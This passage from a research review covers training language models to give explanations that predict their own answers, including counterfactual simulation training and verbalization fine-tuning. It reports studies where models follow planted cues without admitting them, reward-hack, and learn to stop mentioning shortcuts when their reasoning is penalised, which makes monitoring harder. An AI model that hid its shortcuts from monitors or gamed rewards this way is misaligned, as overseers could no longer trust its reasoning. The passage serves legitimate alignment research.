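The experiments closest to a pure reward for predictability train models on mathematics without an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B solve each problem 32 times and rewarded every solution whose final answer matched the most common one. The majority answer acts like a prediction based on the model's current answers.

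At first, this training roughly doubled accuracy on new competition problems, because answers a model gives frequently are more likely to be right. But on the hardest of three training sets, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward rose sharply. The model had become very easy to predict because it now gave almost every problem the same final answer, after essentially random text that explained nothing.

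*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when a model is rewarded for giving its most likely answer, the probability of that answer approaches 1, whether or not it is correct. Shafayat and colleagues add that a model can also earn the maximum reward by giving the same response to every problem. Such a model would be certain of its answer but not really bland in the ordinary sense, because few people would guess that it answers every problem the same way.

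Rewarding agreement does not always cause collapse. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that a math-specialized Qwen model improved under majority voting, while a general-purpose one trained on science questions improved briefly and then converged toward a single output. A small Llama model also improved under majority voting after they fine-tuned it on explicit reasoning. The fine-tuning raised the share of responses in which the reasoning supported the answer, which suggests that a reward for agreement is less dangerous when the model's reasoning already supports its answers.

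Whether errors in the reward accumulate may also depend on what they have in common. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the differences between majority-vote rewards and checked answers share a component across a batch of questions. Similarly, a predictor's unrelated wrong guesses would push the target model in conflicting directions and partly cancel, while a shared bias would push the model steadily in one direction.

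### What can hold behavior in place

Explanation training usually includes restraints that these experiments lacked, and the last premise fails to the extent that they work.

The most obvious way to keep behavior from becoming bland is to reward correct answers. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared majority-vote rewards with correct-answer rewards for Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems. Agreement among the model's answers rose much faster with majority voting, but this did not improve accuracy. A correctness reward would stop a model from giving every problem the same answer, but it would not protect a choice between two equally good answers, and it would discourage unusual answers that were wrong. Hase and Potts used no correctness reward, yet accuracy usually changed by only one or two points. That rules out a collapse like the one in mathematics training, though individual answers may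 still have changed.

Developers can also penalize drift from the original model. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average difference between the log-probabilities that the new and original models give to the new model's responses. If β is the weight on this penalty and Δ is the extra reward for the ordinary answer, the best trade-off multiplies the original odds of that answer by e^(Δ/β). The table applies this standard formula to a model that originally gives the ordinary answer 60% of the time.

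| Penalty weight β | Ordinary answers when explanations do not help (Δ = 0.8) | Ordinary answers when explanations work well (Δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 61% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 71% |
| 0.001 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

Shafayat and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001, so its failure to prevent collapse is not surprising. A stronger penalty would help, but if it covered the whole response, it would also limit how much the explanations could improve. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that tuning such penalties does not solve the underlying problem, because maximizing expected reward itself concentrates a model on a few outcomes.

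Fixed labels worked better. When Shafayat and colleagues used the original model's majority answers as labels and never updated them, training remained stable and reached similar accuracy. They could also avoid the collapse by stopping early, using a test set with known answers, made up of 1% of the problems. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse considerably. They suggest that on hard problems, it is easier for a model to learn to agree with itself than to learn the task. Similarly, when the reasons for an answer are hard to put into words, it may be easier for a target model to change the answer than to explain it.

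Hase and Potts renew their labels before each round, but they also train the target model to keep giving its current answers to some of the altered questions. They include these answers for 80% of the questions with cues and 20% of their more general questions. This limits changes in the answers that the predictor has to guess. Because the training uses the current model's answers, they could still drift slowly over several rounds.

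For the general questions, Hase and Potts select cases in which the target model and the predictor disagree about the right answer. The predictor's own opinion is then a poor guide, so the predictor has to rely on the target model's reasoning. This selection increases the value of informative explanations, but also of conforming to the predictor's opinion. If the two models agree on 75 of 100 ordinary questions, the target model could move closer to the predictor's opinion on only 25. After selection, it could do so on every question. Fixing the labels within a round removes only the direct incentive to conform. In two of the eight comparisons reported, predictions improved because the answers became easier to guess, not because the reasoning became more helpful.

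### Variety lost in other kinds of training

Language models often become less varied after *preference training*, in which developers train a model to give responses that people or other models judge to be better. This is only an analogy for explanation training, because none of the following studies rewarded a model for being predictable.

The analogy has some theoretical support. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) considers a person who has no strong preference between two synonyms. Standard preference training can still produce a model that almost always uses one of them. A small difference in reward can have a similarly large effect in the table of drift penalties.

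The most detailed evidence shows that preference training is only one source of the loss of variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed three lines of 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models trained from the same base model. It generated 16 responses to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each training stage as a share of the base model's variety.

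| Line of models | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes out its reasoning) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

The largest losses of variety came from imitating examples. The Think models learned from the reasoning of just two other models, which probably explains why they lost so much at that stage. Reinforcement learning alone preserved most of the variety, and in the Think line it slightly increased variety even without a drift penalty. So optimizing a reward does not always make a model uniform. Imitation may be the greater risk for explanation training that relies on rewritten examples, since one model's rewrites could standardize the wording of the explanations even if the answers stay the same.

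Some of the lost variety was also undesirable, because it consisted of different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct responses, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming tasks and 83% on a test of following detailed instructions. Counting different words would have missed much of the loss, because the models' wording stayed varied or became more varied while their responses became more similar in meaning.

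Other researchers have studied similarity across models, which is closer to blandness than repetition within one model is. If models resemble one another, a predictor can guess what one will write without having studied it. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity among a model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

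*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers overstate the effect. Jiang and colleagues had used responses to unrelated requests as their baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some sameness remains unexplained. In a new sample of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river.

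It is less clear whether the lost variety can be recovered without retraining. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use are not enough, but they tested only suppressing the model's reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably produced more varied responses, which suggests that some of the alternatives were still available. Models also do not always lose variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the data, responses can be more varied than the examples they are supposed to match, and that fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety.

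## Counterfactual simulation training: what moved

In February 2026, Hase and Potts published experiments that bear directly on whether a reward for predictability changes a model's reasoning or its answers. In their method, *counterfactual simulation training*, a predictor guesses the model's answers with and without seeing its reasoning. The guesses made without the reasoning serve as a baseline before and after training. With planted cues, the reasoning became far more informative while the baseline hardly changed. With more general questions, the gains were small, and on two of four datasets they came from changes in the answers.

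### Two kinds of altered question

In the cue experiments, each question has two options, and the altered question is the original without its cue. Hase and Potts train on six cues. Two mark an option as correct, with a tick or a programmer's comment, "correct answer, do not show to LLM". Two supply a fake answer key, and two cite well-known professors, Robert Sapolsky and Steven Pinker. Six other cues appear only in tests. In one, the user's boss will fire him unless he can explain the suggested answer, and in another, the user got the answer from a Ouija board.

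The test cues are weaker. They changed gpt-oss-120b's answer on 16% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 35% for the training cues. Chance accounts for a small part of both figures, because the model gives different answers 4% of the time when asked the same question twice without a cue.

For the general questions, a language model writes the altered version after reading six examples of suitable changes. One example changes a question about which organisms appear first after a forest fire to ask which appear last. Another replaces a mixture of salt and water with the atmosphere of Venus and again asks which substance is the solvent. The language model writes up to ten versions of each question to try to find one on which the target model and the predictor disagree about the right answer.

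In the cue experiments, the relevant change always removes something visible in the prompt, so an explanation can cover it in one sentence. But a general question can change in many ways that the target model cannot predict when it writes its reasoning.

### One round of training

At the start of each round, the target model answers both versions of every question. It answers the original version once if the question has a cue and 16 times if it is a general question. The predictor then guesses the target model's answer to the altered version, once with the model's reasoning and once with only its original answer. Each guess is the majority of three attempts, because commercial services can return different one-letter answers up to 10% of the time even on settings meant to prevent this. The predictor's prompt includes a warning that the target model makes mistakes, so the correct answer to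 the altered question is not a reliable guess.

Hase and Potts base the reward on both guesses. The table shows the usual result for a question with a cue, since a predictor that doesn't see the reasoning rarely suspects that the cue changed the answer.

| Target model's response | Guess with the reasoning | Guess without the reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue and acknowledges it | Right | Wrong | 5 |
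| Is not swayed and says so | Right | Right | 1 |
| Follows the cue without acknowledging it | Wrong | Wrong | −1 |
| Is not swayed but blames the cue | Wrong | Right | −5 |

The last row discourages false confessions, in which the model blames the cue for an answer it would have given anyway. In the earlier example, the cue changed 35 of 100 answers and matched the model's own choice on 10 more. Blaming the cue all 45 times would now earn 35 × 5 − 10 × 5 = 125 points, compared with 35 × 5 + 10 = 185 for blaming it only when it changed the answer.

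If none of the target model's responses led to a correct guess, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning. The copy sees both questions, both answers and the reasoning behind each. When a cue changed the answer, the copy must begin with strong reasons for the answer the model gives without the cue, state that the cue is making it change that answer, and end with the original answer. When the cue made no difference, the copy must say so. It has ten attempts to write reasoning that lets the predictor guess correctly. It succeeds almost every time with cues, but at most 70% to 80% of the time with general questions.

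The training then raises the probability of the good responses and lowers that of the bad ones. For a good response with explanation e⁺ and answer y⁺, and a bad one with e⁻ and y⁻, the loss is

L = −R log p(e⁺,y⁺|x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(e⁻,y⁻|x) + ε).

R is the size of the reward, either 1 or 5, and ε is a small number that keeps the second logarithm finite. The first term falls as the good response becomes more probable, and the second rises as the bad response becomes more probable. If p is the probability of a whole response, as the formula implies, it is tiny for a passage of more than 100 words, so the second term barely affects the weights. That would fit Hase and Potts's observation that replacing 0.4 with 0.1 or 1 made little difference. However, the code may apply the penalty word by word, which would make it stronger.

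Training has more opportunity to change the model's answers in the general setting than in the cue setting, because the good responses are produced differently. With cues, the target model answers each original question once, and any rewrite has to keep that answer. The good responses therefore never show the model ignoring a cue on a question where the cue had changed its answer. In the general setting, the model attempts each question 16 times and may give both answers, so training can favor whichever one leads the predictor to guess correctly.

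Hase and Potts repeat this for up to six rounds, with 5 passes through the data per round for cues and usually 20 for general questions. Their target models are gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen3 models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters. The predictors are DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model. Besides MMLU, they use SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, two sets of moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark (commonsense morality and justice), and the law questions from MMLU-Pro.

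### Large gains on cues

Because cues change only a minority of answers, plain accuracy can be misleading. If a cue changes 35% of answers, a predictor that always expects no change is right 65% of the time without detecting anything. Hase and Potts therefore use the *G-mean*, the geometric mean of the predictor's success on the two kinds of case:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate)).

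*Recall* is the share of cue-driven answers that the predictor correctly predicts would change without the cue. The *false positive rate* is the share of other answers that it wrongly predicts would change. A predictor that never predicts a change has a recall of 0, and one that always predicts a change has a false positive rate of 100%, so both have a G-mean of 0.

Training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 percentage points on SNLI, the two ETHICS sets and the law questions, and by 35 points on MMLU. On SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87% with a false positive rate below 3%. The G-mean formula gives a gain of about 57 points for those recall figures, more than the largest reported gain, so the figures may come from a different run. When the predictor wasn't shown the reasoning, its G-mean stayed about the same. Hase and Potts conclude that changes in the reasoning, not in the answers, produced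 the gains.

One of the paper's examples shows the kind of reasoning the model produces after training. A woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Without that remark, gpt-oss-120b answers yes. With it, the model answers no both before and after training. Before training, the model mentions the user's opinion in its reasoning but justifies the answer by "moral standards". After training, it first reasons that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would answer yes, then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

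This follows the rewriting instructions closely. The reasoning now states outright the target model's predicted answer to the altered question ("I would answer 'Yes'"). But the model cannot see that question when it writes the reasoning, so it still needs some information about its own behavior to usually predict correctly.

The new reasoning may also help cause the answer it reports. After the model has argued for "yes", the sentence about deferring to the user provides a reason to answer "no". This could happen even if the user's opinion previously affected the answer in some other way. The explanation would then be accurate for the trained model without revealing how the original model reached the same answer.

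The models already had some of the ability to report cues before training. When Hase and Potts described the prediction test in the largest Qwen3 model's instructions, its G-mean rose by 11 points, compared with 36 points from training. Telling the model to be faithful or to give an exhaustive account of its reasoning worked less well, and giving gpt-oss-120b more reasoning effort hardly helped.

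The models improved on cues and subjects that were not in their training. On the new cues, the largest Qwen3 model's G-mean rose from 35% to 70%, and the smallest model's from 35% to 61%. A smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, trained only on MMLU questions, also improved on three other question sets.

| Test questions | G-mean before training | G-mean after training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51% | 79% |
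| ARC (school science) | 55% | 90% |
| ETHICS (commonsense morality) | 36% | 64% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 25% | 72% |

Rewriting contributed a lot to these results. Hase and Potts compared it with plain reinforcement learning, which used eight attempts per question and no rewrites. The G-mean reached 78% in two hours with rewriting, but took more than ten hours with plain reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar cues, it reached 81% with rewriting and about 67% without. Plain reinforcement learning also lengthened the average reasoning from 137 to 187 words, perhaps because longer reasoning was more likely to mention the cue. With rewriting, the average stayed almost the same, at 133 words.

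### Small gains on general questions

For general questions, Hase and Potts report the predictor's ordinary accuracy, which training raised by about 2 percentage points on SNLI. The explanation gain grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 on the justice questions. If the 2-point rise on SNLI comes from the same run, the extra explanation gain accounts for less than half of it, and a higher baseline accounts for the rest.

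On the commonsense moral questions and the law questions, the improvement came from a higher baseline. The predictor became more accurate without reading the reasoning, so the answers had become easier to guess. On MMLU, accuracy fell slightly both with and without the reasoning. Leaving out MMLU, Hase and Potts attribute the improvement to the reasoning in six of eight comparisons. These six are all four cue comparisons and two of the four on general questions.

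The SNLI gains include at least one explanation that seems to have become more accurate. In the original question, a man with a backpack is looking at white objects on the ground, and the task is to judge whether it follows that he is hiking. The target model answers no, and before training its reasoning mentions that he may be on a street. In the altered question, he stands on a mountain trail. The predictor relies on the remark about the street and predicts that the answer will change to yes, but the model still answers no. After training, the reasoning gives the possibility that he could be standing, which applies equally well on a trail, and the predictor guesses correctly.

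One possible reason the baseline rose on the other two datasets is that, with 16 attempts per question, training can select among the model's answers as well as its explanations. For example, if the model sometimes answers "yes" and sometimes "no" to a moral question, and the predictor predicts the same answer to a closely related question, training will favor original answers that match the model's answer to the related one. Hase and Potts describe the result as greater consistency. That may be an improvement, but the model could also give the same answer to two questions that should get different answers.

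Some of the rise might also be unrelated to training. The questions were chosen because the target model and the predictor disagreed on them, and the models were often uncertain on these datasets. If a disagreement came from an unlucky sample, it would tend to disappear when the target model answered again, and the baseline would rise. Taking the majority of three answers reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Retesting an untrained model on the same questions would show how large the effect is.

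The small gains on general questions are also hard to compare with the large gains on cues, because a 2-point rise in accuracy and a 35-point rise in G-mean are not on the same scale. This difference in measures matters even more for the baseline.

### What a flat G-mean can hide

Recall covers only the answers that the cue changed, and the false positive rate covers only those it did not. The G-mean therefore depends very little on how many answers fall into each group. If a target model stopped following most cues, the predictor's G-mean without the reasoning could stay the same.

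The following table illustrates this with 100 invented questions. Without the reasoning, the predictor flags the cue in 10% of cue-driven answers and 5% of the others. With the reasoning, it flags every acknowledged cue and wrongly flags a cue in 2% of the other cases.

| Target model | Answers changed by the cue | Cues acknowledged | G-mean without reasoning | G-mean with reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning |
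|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35 | 4 | 31% | 33% | 65% |
| Acknowledges more cues | 35 | 30 | 31% | 92% | 65% |
| Stops following most of the cues it hides | 5 | 4 | 31% | 89% | 91% |

The model in the last row acknowledges no more cues than before, yet its G-mean with the reasoning rises by 56 points. Recall improves because the hidden cases disappear, leaving four acknowledged cues out of five. The model's answers changed on 30 questions, but the G-mean without the reasoning does not reflect this. Ordinary accuracy without the reasoning would have shown the change, since it rises from 65% to 91%.

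A flat baseline still provides some information. On ARC questions, the predictor's G-mean for gpt-oss-120b without the reasoning was 57%, so the predictor evidently attributed answers to the cue quite often, probably because these questions are easy. When a model that is right 98.5% of the time picks a wrong answer that matches the cue, the cue is the obvious explanation. If training had stopped the model from following the most blatant cues but no others, the remaining cases would have been harder to detect, and the baseline would have fallen. It stayed at 57%, while the G-mean with the reasoning rose from 61% to 84%. This is evidence against some changes in which cues the model follows, but not against a change in how many it follows.

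The cue influence rate is more direct evidence. It stayed roughly constant in sufficiently large models, which rules out the last row of the table for those models. If a cue changes about as many answers as before and the predictor detects far more of them, the reasoning must now mention cues that it previously left out. The main conclusion about cues is therefore probably right for large models, though the evidence for it is the cue influence rate, not the flat baseline. For smaller models, more of the gain could come from changed answers.

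The rate could stay at 35% even if many individual answers changed. The model might stop following cues on some questions and start following them on others, where they are easier to acknowledge.

### Balancing the reasoning against the answers

The influence rate stayed roughly constant partly because Hase and Potts chose the rewards with that in mind. Giving extra weight to acknowledged cues encourages the model both to acknowledge cues and to follow them, as in the toy model of the two pulls.

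Suppose a cue changes 35 of 100 answers, and every question ends up with a good response. If all responses have equal weight, those that follow the cue make up 35% of the total. If each cue-following response instead gets a weight of 5, their share rises to 73%, and at a weight of 10 it rises to 84%. Training on each response reinforces an answer the model already gave, but on new questions the model may lean toward following the cue because those responses carried more weight.

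Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 to balance the predictor's performance against changes in the cues' influence. They report that higher weights can make cues more influential, while lower weights can both make the predictor more accurate and make cues less influential. A developer who wants a model that resists cues might prefer a lower weight. One who wants to change only the reasoning would need to adjust the weight for each model, because the weight that keeps influence constant in a large model may not do so in a small one.

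A simpler version that gave every successful response a reward of 1 and ignored the unsuccessful ones worked less well. It removed both the extra weight and the negative examples, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

The second safeguard is extra training on the target model's current answers to altered questions, each with a weight of 1. Hase and Potts include 80% of these answers in the cue experiments but only 20% in the general ones, so the safeguard did less to keep answers from changing in the general experiments, where such changes sometimes drove the gains. That may not be the reason, because the two settings also differ in the number of attempts, the passes through the data and the type of question. Repeatedly training a model on an answer it gives with low confidence could even make that answer more certain, and so easier to predict.

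Task accuracy provides another check on whether answers changed, and the check is stronger when accuracy is high. When Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b on ARC questions, its accuracy was 98.5% both before and after training. Any answer that changed must have been wrong either before or after, so at most 3% of the answers can have changed. Accuracy this high presumably comes from questions without misleading cues. If so, it would be good evidence that the answers to the altered questions stayed the same, but it would not show how often the model followed a cue.

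On a harder set of science and engineering questions not used in training, accuracy went from 90.2% to 90.1%. Nearly 20% of those answers could still have changed, because newly correct answers could offset newly wrong ones. The test was meant to check whether training had damaged the model's ability to reason, and it shows that it had not, but it is weak evidence that the model kept its old answers.

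### Where the training failed

The gains largely disappeared when the cues were against an option instead of for it. Hase and Potts trained the largest Qwen3 model on four such *dissuading* cues, including a comment that marked an option as incorrect. These cues changed 18% of its answers, close to the 22% for ordinary cues. But the G-mean on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for ordinary cues.

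The failure is surprising because every question has two options, so a warning against A amounts to recommending B. The model also learned to explain the training questions perfectly, so the rewriting had given it suitable examples. Hase and Potts point out that language models have long had trouble with negation. Whatever the reason, the model learned to report when it was agreeing with something in the prompt but not when it was disagreeing, so it did not learn a general habit of reporting what changed its answer.

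Another test reversed the usual arrangement: the original question had no cue, and the altered one contained one of the six training cues, chosen at random. To be predictable, gpt-oss-20b had to explain in advance how it would respond to a cue that was not in the original question. It learned to discuss cues, but it had to guess which one would appear, and a random guess among six is right about 17% of the time. When its reasoning explained how it would treat a comment marking the correct answer but the altered question cited a professor, the explanation did not help the predictor.

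Hase and Potts suggest that the same problem may explain the small gains on general questions. An explanation can include every consideration behind one answer and still omit the fact that matters for the next question, so low scores on general questions don't necessarily mean that the explanations are dishonest. The same problem may also help explain why the model's answers sometimes changed on these questions instead of its explanations. When a model can't identify which facts the predictor will need, it is hard to find better explanations, but more regular answers still earn the reward.

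Learning to acknowledge cues also did not make a model's reasoning more useful on general questions, or vice versa. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later trained models on a more specific task, predicting how edits to a prompt would change their behavior. Because the model is given the edit, it doesn't have to guess what to explain. The ability to predict these changes did generalize to settings outside the training.

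## Other training experiments and what they changed

Counterfactual simulation training uses a single reward for both the reasoning and the answers, so experimenters have to work out afterward which of them changed. Other experiments target only one of the two, which makes it easier to see whether a change in the reasoning also changes the answers.

### Admitting cues or ignoring them

Turpin and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to say that cues influence it and another to ignore them. They call the first method *verbalization fine-tuning*. For this method, they started with questions where a cue changed the model's answer but the model's reasoning did not mention the cue. For each question, they took the reasoning the model wrote without the cue and had Claude Sonnet 4 edit it as little as possible so that it attributed the answer to the cue and ended with the answer the cue suggested.

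One question is about a state law against buying from companies that do business with Cuba. Without a cue, the model reasons that the law interferes with federal authority and picks C. In the version with a cue, the experimenters forced the model to answer B before reasoning. The edited reasoning keeps much of the legal analysis but adds that the earlier answer is influencing it, and ends with B.

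When the cue made no difference to the answer, verbalization fine-tuning trains the model on its reasoning from the version without the cue. The rival method, *consistency training*, does this for every question, even where the cue had changed the answer, so the two methods partly overlap. Turpin and colleagues trained both copies of the model on two kinds of cue, a black square next to an option and the forced first answer. They then tested them on five other kinds, such as a Stanford professor's opinion and an answer that appears in the prompt's metadata.

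They then put both copies, along with an untreated one, through reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. On 90% of the questions, a cue pointed to a wrong answer, and the reward went to that answer. The other questions had no cue, and the reward went to the correct answer. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. The table gives averages for the five kinds of cue that neither method used in training. *Hidden influence* is the share of all responses that follow the cue without admitting it.

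| | Untreated | Trained to admit cues | Trained to ignore cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before reinforcement learning** | | | |
| Cue influence rate | 10% | about 10% to 11% | 2.5% |
| Admission rate | 8% | 43% | 4% |
| Hidden influence | 9% | 6% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy without cues | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| **After reinforcement learning** | | | |
| Cue influence rate | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Admission rate | 11% | 94% | 1% |
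| Hidden influence | 88% | 6% | 99% |
| Accuracy without cues | 65% | 63% | 60% |

Turpin and colleagues write only that verbalization fine-tuning slightly raised the cue influence rate, *a*. The estimate of 10% to 11% for *a* comes from the hidden influence rate and the admission rate, *v*, because hidden influence equals a(1 − v). In the toy model of the two pulls, a(1 − v) is also the predictor's error rate.

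Before reinforcement learning, ignoring cues worked better than admitting them, as the toy model would predict at such low rates of influence and admission. The model that admits cues would have needed an admission rate of about 75% to match the model that ignores them.

The order reversed once the flawed reward had taught all three models to follow cues almost every time. Their influence rates were then the same, so hidden influence depended only on how often each model admitted following a cue. For three of the five kinds of cue, including the professor's opinion, the model that had learned to ignore cues never admitted following them. This makes monitoring harder, because even one admission would show a developer what to look for in other responses.

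The rise in admissions from 43% to 94% is the most surprising result in the table, because the reward did not depend on admitting anything. The text term in the gradient probably explains the rise. When the model wrote in its reasoning that it would follow a hint, it almost always gave the hinted answer. Such reasoning therefore earned the reward more reliably than reasoning that worked through the question, so training strengthened it. The untreated model rarely wrote such reasoning, but it still learned to follow the cues because they were simple enough to exploit without reasoning about them.

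Turpin and colleagues repeated the experiment with three kinds of cue left out of the reinforcement learning. The models still learned to follow these cues about 70% of the time. Hidden influence was 15% for the model that had learned to admit cues, compared with 63% for the untreated model and 66% for the one that had learned to ignore them.

### What an admission tells a reader

A model can raise its admission rate by blaming cues indiscriminately. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained to admit cues falsely blamed an unfamiliar cue only 3% of the time when the cue had not affected its answer. But most answers are unaffected, so more than a third of its admissions would still be wrong. Out of 1,000 responses, roughly 105 would follow the cue and 45 of those would admit it, while about 27 of the other 895 would falsely blame the cue.

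Reinforcement learning first improved the model's ability to identify which answers a cue had influenced, then made it worse. *Balanced accuracy* averages a model's accuracy on influenced and uninfluenced answers, so attributing every answer to the cue scores 50%. It rose from 68% to a peak of 77%, then fell to 57% as the model came to attribute almost every answer to the cue. By then the cue did determine almost every answer, so these explanations were mostly accurate. They would mislead readers if the model were given cues that did not influence it.

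After reinforcement learning, the admission rate more than doubled, but individual admissions became less useful for counterfactual simulation. Before it, most admissions named both the cue's answer and the one that the model's analysis favored. Afterward, most were like this one: "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C." That sentence is enough to alert a monitor, but not to predict what the model would answer without the hint. The questions have four options, so a predictor who learns that the hint caused C still has to choose among the other three.

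Verbalization fine-tuning also changed the model's behavior slightly. Accuracy on questions without cues fell by three percentage points, so at least three answers in 100 changed. The model also occasionally used some of the new phrasing on ordinary questions, writing that its "data" pointed to an answer when the prompt contained no hint. In one response it reported a bias toward the first options it had considered. Turpin and colleagues do not know whether the model invented this bias or was disclosing a real one for the first time.

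The paper also warns that the method could cause some of the behavior it exposes. The cues in its experiments were easy to exploit without mentioning them in writing, so the untreated model exploited them as much as the others did. On a harder task, where a model has to plan a shortcut in writing before taking it, a model that habitually writes about shortcuts might find ones it would otherwise have missed.

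### A penalty on written reasoning

In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for *reward hacks* to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are solutions that satisfy the grader without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of forum posts, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

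Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but hacking itself did not decline. Signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages measure different things, but they can be compared as counts if the features of the model's solutions track the true number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were openly discussed. By the end there were 126, about 46 of them silent and 80 openly discussed. Silent shortcuts quadrupled, while open ones fell by only a tenth. Words about hacking must therefore have become rarer for other reasons as well, perhaps because the model mentioned each shortcut less often.

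Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning changed its wording. The comparison does not explain the extra shortcuts, which reinforcement learning can produce without any penalty on the text.

A small change to the toy model shows how a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts can end up discouraging only the mention of them. Let *a* now be the share of responses that take a shortcut and *v* the share of those that discuss it. If each shortcut earns an extra reward *g* from the task and each discussed shortcut costs a penalty *c*, the average effect on the reward is

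R = ga − cav,

and the pulls are

∂R/∂a = g − cv and ∂R/∂v = −ca.

Training always pushes the model to discuss its shortcuts less, but it pushes the model to take fewer shortcuts only while *v*, the share it discusses, is greater than g/c, the gain from a shortcut divided by the penalty for discussing one. Suppose that a shortcut gains 0.5 and the penalty is 1. When the model discusses 89% of its shortcuts, the expected penalty is 0.89, so the model does better without them. As it learns to discuss fewer of them, the expected penalty shrinks, and once it discusses fewer than half, taking shortcuts raises its reward. In Google's run, shortcuts became more common while the model still discussed about 64% of them, which would fit a penalty that was small compared with the gain from a shortcut.

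Rewarding correct predictions encourages a model to admit using a shortcut, since a predictor that reads about the shortcut can anticipate its effects. In the original toy model, the incentive to admit was +a. If a developer adds a penalty *c* for reasoning that mentions a cue, the net incentive becomes a(1 − c). A penalty greater than the reward for a correct guess (c > 1) therefore reverses the effect of explanation training, even though the developer still rewards predictability.

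### Reasoning written for a reader

Before researchers used prediction as the reward, they had trained models to write for a second model. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues reported that *prover-verifier games* make a model's solutions more legible (easier to follow and check). As Turpin and colleagues describe it, this approach trains models that write solutions against models that verify them.

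The verifier in such a game judges whether a solution is correct, not what the solver would do if the problem changed. A model could guess an answer and then write a flawless proof of it, which would pass the verifier without revealing the guess. Rewarding legibility can also change the answers and make them less accurate, because a solver that has to convince a weak verifier may do better by giving up a correct answer that it can't justify simply.

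In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning according to how much information it carries about the model's own output, so the training needs neither labels nor a monitor. They first tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative through other training: one trained to compress its reasoning, one trained to evade a monitor, and one fine-tuned on synthetic documents. Monitors did better on all three after this training.

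They also trained models without this damage. Monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer. The second result suggests that the training changed how the models reach their answers as well as what they write. Agreement between reasoning and output also increased in every setting, which could reflect a change in either one.

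### Predicting the effect of an edit

A model can also learn to predict its own behavior without changing the reasoning it writes for users. *Would this change your answer?* trains models on follow-up questions about responses they have already given. The questions come from behavior that occurs without planted cues. An AI investigator reads a model's responses to real users' prompts, picks out something unexpected, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and samples new responses to each version.

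In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B had to describe a short piece of code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, although the function returns values from 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the parameters to *a* and *b*, the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses. The original names had apparently led it to treat the parameters as a minimum and a maximum.

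Each investigation provides data for two kinds of training. The first uses true-or-false claims, such as that renaming the parameters would change the answer. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. The second uses open-ended explanations. The model has to say why it behaved as it did, list the experiments that support each cause, and mention the hypotheses that failed.

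The experimenters trained Qwen3-8B with roughly 37,000 claims and Qwen3.5-397B with roughly 40,000. Claude Opus investigated the smaller model. The larger model investigated itself, so its improvement cannot come from copying a stronger model.

They then tested both models on planted cues that neither had been trained on. Some questions asked whether a Reddit poster had behaved badly and included the user's opinion. Others were quiz questions with cues like those of Hase and Potts. In every test case the model had given the answer the cue suggested, but in half of them it would have given that answer anyway. The table shows how often each model attributed its answer to the cue, first when the cue had changed the answer and then when it had not.

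| Model and task | Cue | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
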